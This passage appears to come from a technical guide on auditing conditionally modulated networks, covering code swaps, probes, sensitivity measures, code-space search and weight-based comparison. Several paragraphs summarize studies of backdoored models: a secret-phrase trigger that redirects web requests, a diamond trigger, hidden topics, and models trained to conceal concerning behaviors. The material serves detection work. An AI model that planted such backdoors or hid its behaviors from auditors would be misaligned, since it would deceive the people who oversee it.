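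*EmoMind* (Mohammed, Gu and Fang, 2026) applies a code swap to a system that rewrites neutral video captions to match a viewer's emotions. The code consists of 34 emotion strengths estimated from a brain scan. Each of 72 test clips received another clip's code. The original clip's emotion was still the strongest in 2.8% of the new captions, about the 2.9% expected by chance if all 34 emotions are equally common. GPT-4o, which received emotion words instead of a code, kept the original emotion in 8.3% of cases. So in this system the emotion comes from the code, not the caption. However, the code enters as extra tokens that the network processes through attention, so the result shows that the test works but isn't evidence about FiLM.

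An auditor can also replace the whole generator, the module that processes the condition, with one from another point in training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. This worked after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs and never worked in the others. They then put the module from the end of training into earlier versions of the model. In the runs where the finished model could draw small blue circles on request, versions from around step 6,000 onward could now draw them too. The rest of the network had therefore learned to draw them before the module learned to supply the right code.

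### Probe the codes and the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a code, such as whether a question is about color. High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that the code represents the property. A linear probe on d numbers can fit any yes-or-no labels for up to d + 1 examples, unless their codes happen to have a special arrangement, such as three on one line. The CLEVR network has 1,024 scales and shifts per question, so a probe could fit 1,000 questions perfectly even if the labels were random.

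The probe therefore has to predict the labels of new questions, and it should do much better than the same probe trained on shuffled labels. Training a second probe on the words of the question is also useful, because the generator can only pass on information from its input. A code can predict an attribute without controlling it, as with the style channels of StyleGAN2.

The choice of test examples can decide the result. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured whether each of 213 public adapters for two language models made its model safer or riskier in 13 categories of harmful requests. They trained probes on the models' internal states to predict the direction of the change. They also trained a reporter, an extra adapter that makes the model describe the change in words. The table gives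 the accuracy for Qwen3-14B.

| Test | Probe | Reporter | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar adapters, new categories | 64.8% | 66.9% | 43.7% |
| New adapters, familiar categories | 66.4% | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| New adapters, new categories | 45.0% | 56.3% | 48.4% |

The probe looks good in the first row but is less accurate than a constant answer in the last. Its predictions there still carry some information, since they clearly beat the constant answer on a measure that weights each label equally. But much of what the probe learned seems specific to the adapters in its training set. A probe for codes could fail in the same way if its test questions resemble its training questions.

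Each probe covers one question that someone chose in advance. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu presented a language model that answers free-form questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on activations from 500,000 partly generated pictures, with about 2.5 million questions and answers about the finished pictures. A small convolutional network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which take the place of 64 tokens inside the language model.

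At step 6 of 28, the tool's answers about the finished picture were more accurate than those of a larger vision model that received a preview from the same step. Accuracy was low when Yamamoto and colleagues withheld the activations or mixed them up between pictures, so the language model was not just guessing from the questions. But a wrong answer can mean either that the information is missing or that the tool can't extract it. The researchers also tested only one image model, and another language model graded the answers. To use the tool on codes, an auditor could start from the same noise with two different codes and compare the answers, though this is still a proposal.

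An auditor could also check whether a description in words captures everything that matters in a code by rebuilding the code from the description and seeing whether the network behaves the same. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* DiffusionGemma writes text by revising a block of tokens many times, and it passes a continuous vector for each token from one revision to the next. When the researchers replaced these vectors with versions that kept only the eight most probable tokens, scores on coding, math and science tests did not fall. But good test scores can't rule out a rare behavior that depends on the discarded part. Many of the eight tokens were also not interpretable, because late in the process the model often gives nearly all the probability to its first choice and the other seven are arbitrary.

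### Measure sensitivity to each coordinate

The derivative of an output y with respect to a code entry c_j shows how strongly a small change in that entry affects the output. Derivatives alone aren't comparable, because a code's entries can have arbitrary units. Multiplying each by the entry's standard deviation over the recorded codes fixes this:

sensitivity_j = |∂y/∂c_j| × σ_j

An entry with a derivative of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a sensitivity of 0.2. An entry with a derivative of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 10 has a sensitivity of 0.5, so it matters more in practice.

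Testing only small changes to γ can miss a unit that a larger change would switch on. For example, ReLU(γF − 1) with F = 2 has a derivative of zero with respect to γ at γ = 0, although raising γ to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the derivative along the path from γ = 0 to γ = 1. The derivative is 0 for the first half of the path and 2 for the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying this average by the change in γ gives the true change in the output.

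Yamamoto and colleagues used this method on 1,375 components of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which were attention heads, biases and feed-forward layers rather than entries of the modulation code. They used their language model to measure how far an attribute such as door color had changed. Swapping the 4 highest-scoring components between two runs changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and swapping the top 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 13% for 32 random components. Wu and colleagues and Pham and colleagues have tested single code entries in image generators by changing or removing them. Testing one entry at a time can miss effects that need two entries together, as with the cat and dog features in FLUX.

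### Search code space for unwanted behavior

To search for codes that cause an unwanted behavior, an auditor needs a way to score that behavior. The auditor can then sample codes at random or follow the gradient of the score. A harmful code is most dangerous if ordinary users can reach it, so it makes sense to start with the conditions users can enter, then try codes in the recorded range, and then arbitrary vectors.

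The searches by Li and colleagues in BigGAN and by Abdal and colleagues in StyleGAN show that codes far from normal ones can produce pictures outside the training classes. Small changes to a code can do this too. Park and colleagues made the color in the condition slightly more extreme, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). All five runs then produced small blue circles after about 6,000 steps, including those in which the normal request never worked. In an experiment with photographs of faces, a model still didn't draw women with hats on request after 2 million training steps, but it did when the researchers changed its internal representations.

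A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. If one code in a million triggers a behavior, a million random samples have a 63% chance of including such a code. Gradients help only if the score rises gradually toward such a code. A switch made of two steep ReLUs, for instance, has zero gradient outside a narrow range.

If the score comes from a classifier, the search may find codes that merely fool it, so another classifier or a person should judge the results. With Yamamoto and colleagues' tool, the score could be defined in plain words. They trained small adapters for the image model to make the tool answer, for example, "Pencil" instead of "Photography" when asked about a picture's medium. When the pictures were allowed to change only slightly, 41% took on the requested attribute, compared with 17% for an established method. Optimizing the code instead of an adapter would be a natural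 next step for an audit.

### Compare the functions of two codes

An auditor who has studied one code may want to know whether another gives nearly the same function. The simplest way to check is to run the network with each code on the same inputs. If the outputs agree on n random inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of such inputs, or 0.1% for 3,000 inputs. This result doesn't extend to unusual inputs, such as pictures with a hidden trigger. The auditor can also compare the scales directly, without any inputs, but a small difference in the scales can affect the output more than a large one.

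Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, found a way to compare functions from the weights alone. It works for networks made of bilinear layers, in which every output is a polynomial in the inputs. For two such functions f and g, tensor similarity is

sim(f, g) = E[f g] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

where E is the average over normally distributed inputs, and the weights determine this average exactly. Suppose a layer computes c_1 x_1 x_2 + c_2 x_3 x_4. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, and the codes (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71. For (1, 1) and (2, 2) it is 1, because the measure ignores a positive factor. A similarity of exactly 1 proves that two functions are the same apart from such a factor.

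They tested the measure on a network that reads house numbers. Partway through training, they added pictures with a small black diamond, all labeled 9. The network learned this backdoor and answered 9 for 96% of pictures with a diamond, and it still classified 81% of normal test pictures correctly. They scored how clearly each measure separates versions of the network from before and after the pictures were added by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them.

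| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal pictures | 0.09 |
| Weights compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

Unlike the test in the last row, tensor similarity doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it also points to the affected digit. But the calculation uses the known moment when the backdoor entered training, and an auditor with a single network doesn't have versions from before and after that moment to compare.

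Most modulated networks contain ReLUs or layer normalization, which rule out the exact calculation. A bilinear network with modulated features is still polynomial once its code is fixed, so one could use the measure to compare the network directly under two codes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the measure only to compare stages of training.

### Inspect an adapter or ask the model what changed

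Several recent tools are meant to identify what an adapter or full fine-tuning has changed in a language model. In principle they could also compare codes, because changing the code is equivalent to changing the weights. After folding, two networks with input scales s and s′ differ by W diag(s − s′) in each modulated layer.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to write code that sends web requests to a different address whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase. A script summarized the weight change on one page, mainly as lists of the words it affects most, without running any text through the model. A large language model then read this page and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The large language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said the new address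 was intended, the large language model flagged 1 of the 47.

The method found none of 48 backdoored low-rank adapters. A simpler check found 41 of them and 46 of the 47 other models by listing words that the fine-tuned model makes more likely on six ordinary tasks. So running the model worked better than reading its weights, even without the secret phrase. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method.

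Others have detected backdoored adapters from their weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 statistics of each adapter's weight change, and it correctly classified every test adapter in three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the change's size perfectly separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. Bulut's page deliberately leaves out the size of the change, which may explain part of the difference in results. The statistics can suggest that an adapter resembles known backdoored ones, but they don't show what it does.

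A third approach trains the model to report how it has been changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 adapters, each making a model bring up a certain topic if the message contains a secret number. They trained a reporting adapter on most of these and tested it on the remaining 100. With the reporting adapter, one model's answers about the hidden topic scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 without it. But a version trained to name the secret number failed on all 100. If the same holds for codes, it would be easier to learn what a network can do than which rare condition triggers it.

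*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) trained a reporter on hundreds of models with more varied behaviors. The main test used 56 models that had learned to hide a concerning behavior. An automated investigator using this reporter had the right behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The reporter also exposed 7 of 9 models fine-tuned to answer encrypted harmful requests, which someone could do secretly. However, it often describes behaviors from its training that the model doesn't have, so an auditor has to confirm each report by testing the model. A developer could train such a reporter for a modulated language model over many codes, but not for an image generator, which can't answer questions about itself.

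### Changes spread over many layers

Most of these methods work best when a few components cause the behavior. Suppose a code makes each of 28 blocks amplify some feature by 5%. Together they amplify it by a factor of 1.05²⁸, or about 3.9, but swapping the code in a single block changes the result by only about 5%. An auditor could therefore swap the code in all the blocks first, then in half of them, and keep narrowing the range as long as the effect remains.

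Yoshida and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they swapped the outputs of fine-tuning adapters between the safer and riskier model in each pair, one place at a time. These swaps had small effects on a standard reporter's verdict, some of them in the wrong direction. Swapping the outputs of the frozen weights in late layers had the largest effects, probably because those outputs already contain the combined effect of all earlier adapter layers. A swap therefore doesn't always have the most effect where the change began.

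### What a developer would have to disclose

An outside auditor may be able to send requests to a system but not see its codes, generator or weights. The auditor can then test outputs for the conditions that users can enter, but almost every other check depends on what the developer provides.

| Disclosure | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every route by which the condition enters, and who can set or edit the code | Deciding which codes are within reach of users |
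| A log of conditions or codes, with counts and software versions | Finding rare codes and choosing which to fold |
| The exact generator for each version | Recomputing codes and blaming the right part for an error |
| A way to run the network with any supplied code | Swaps and random search, even without the weights |
| The weights of the modulated network | Folding, gradients and comparison of weights |
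| The codes used in training, and the purpose of any fine-tuning | Recognizing unfamiliar codes and unintended changes |

A developer who doesn't want to release the weights could still offer the fourth item through a restricted interface. The auditor would then need some evidence that the interface runs the same network as the public system, such as matching outputs for the same inputs and codes. Sharing logs could also expose personal information contained in the codes. *EmoMind* derives its codes from brain scans, and Yuan's *AnyPhoto* derives part of its code from photographs of faces. In such cases the auditor may have to work on the developer's computers.
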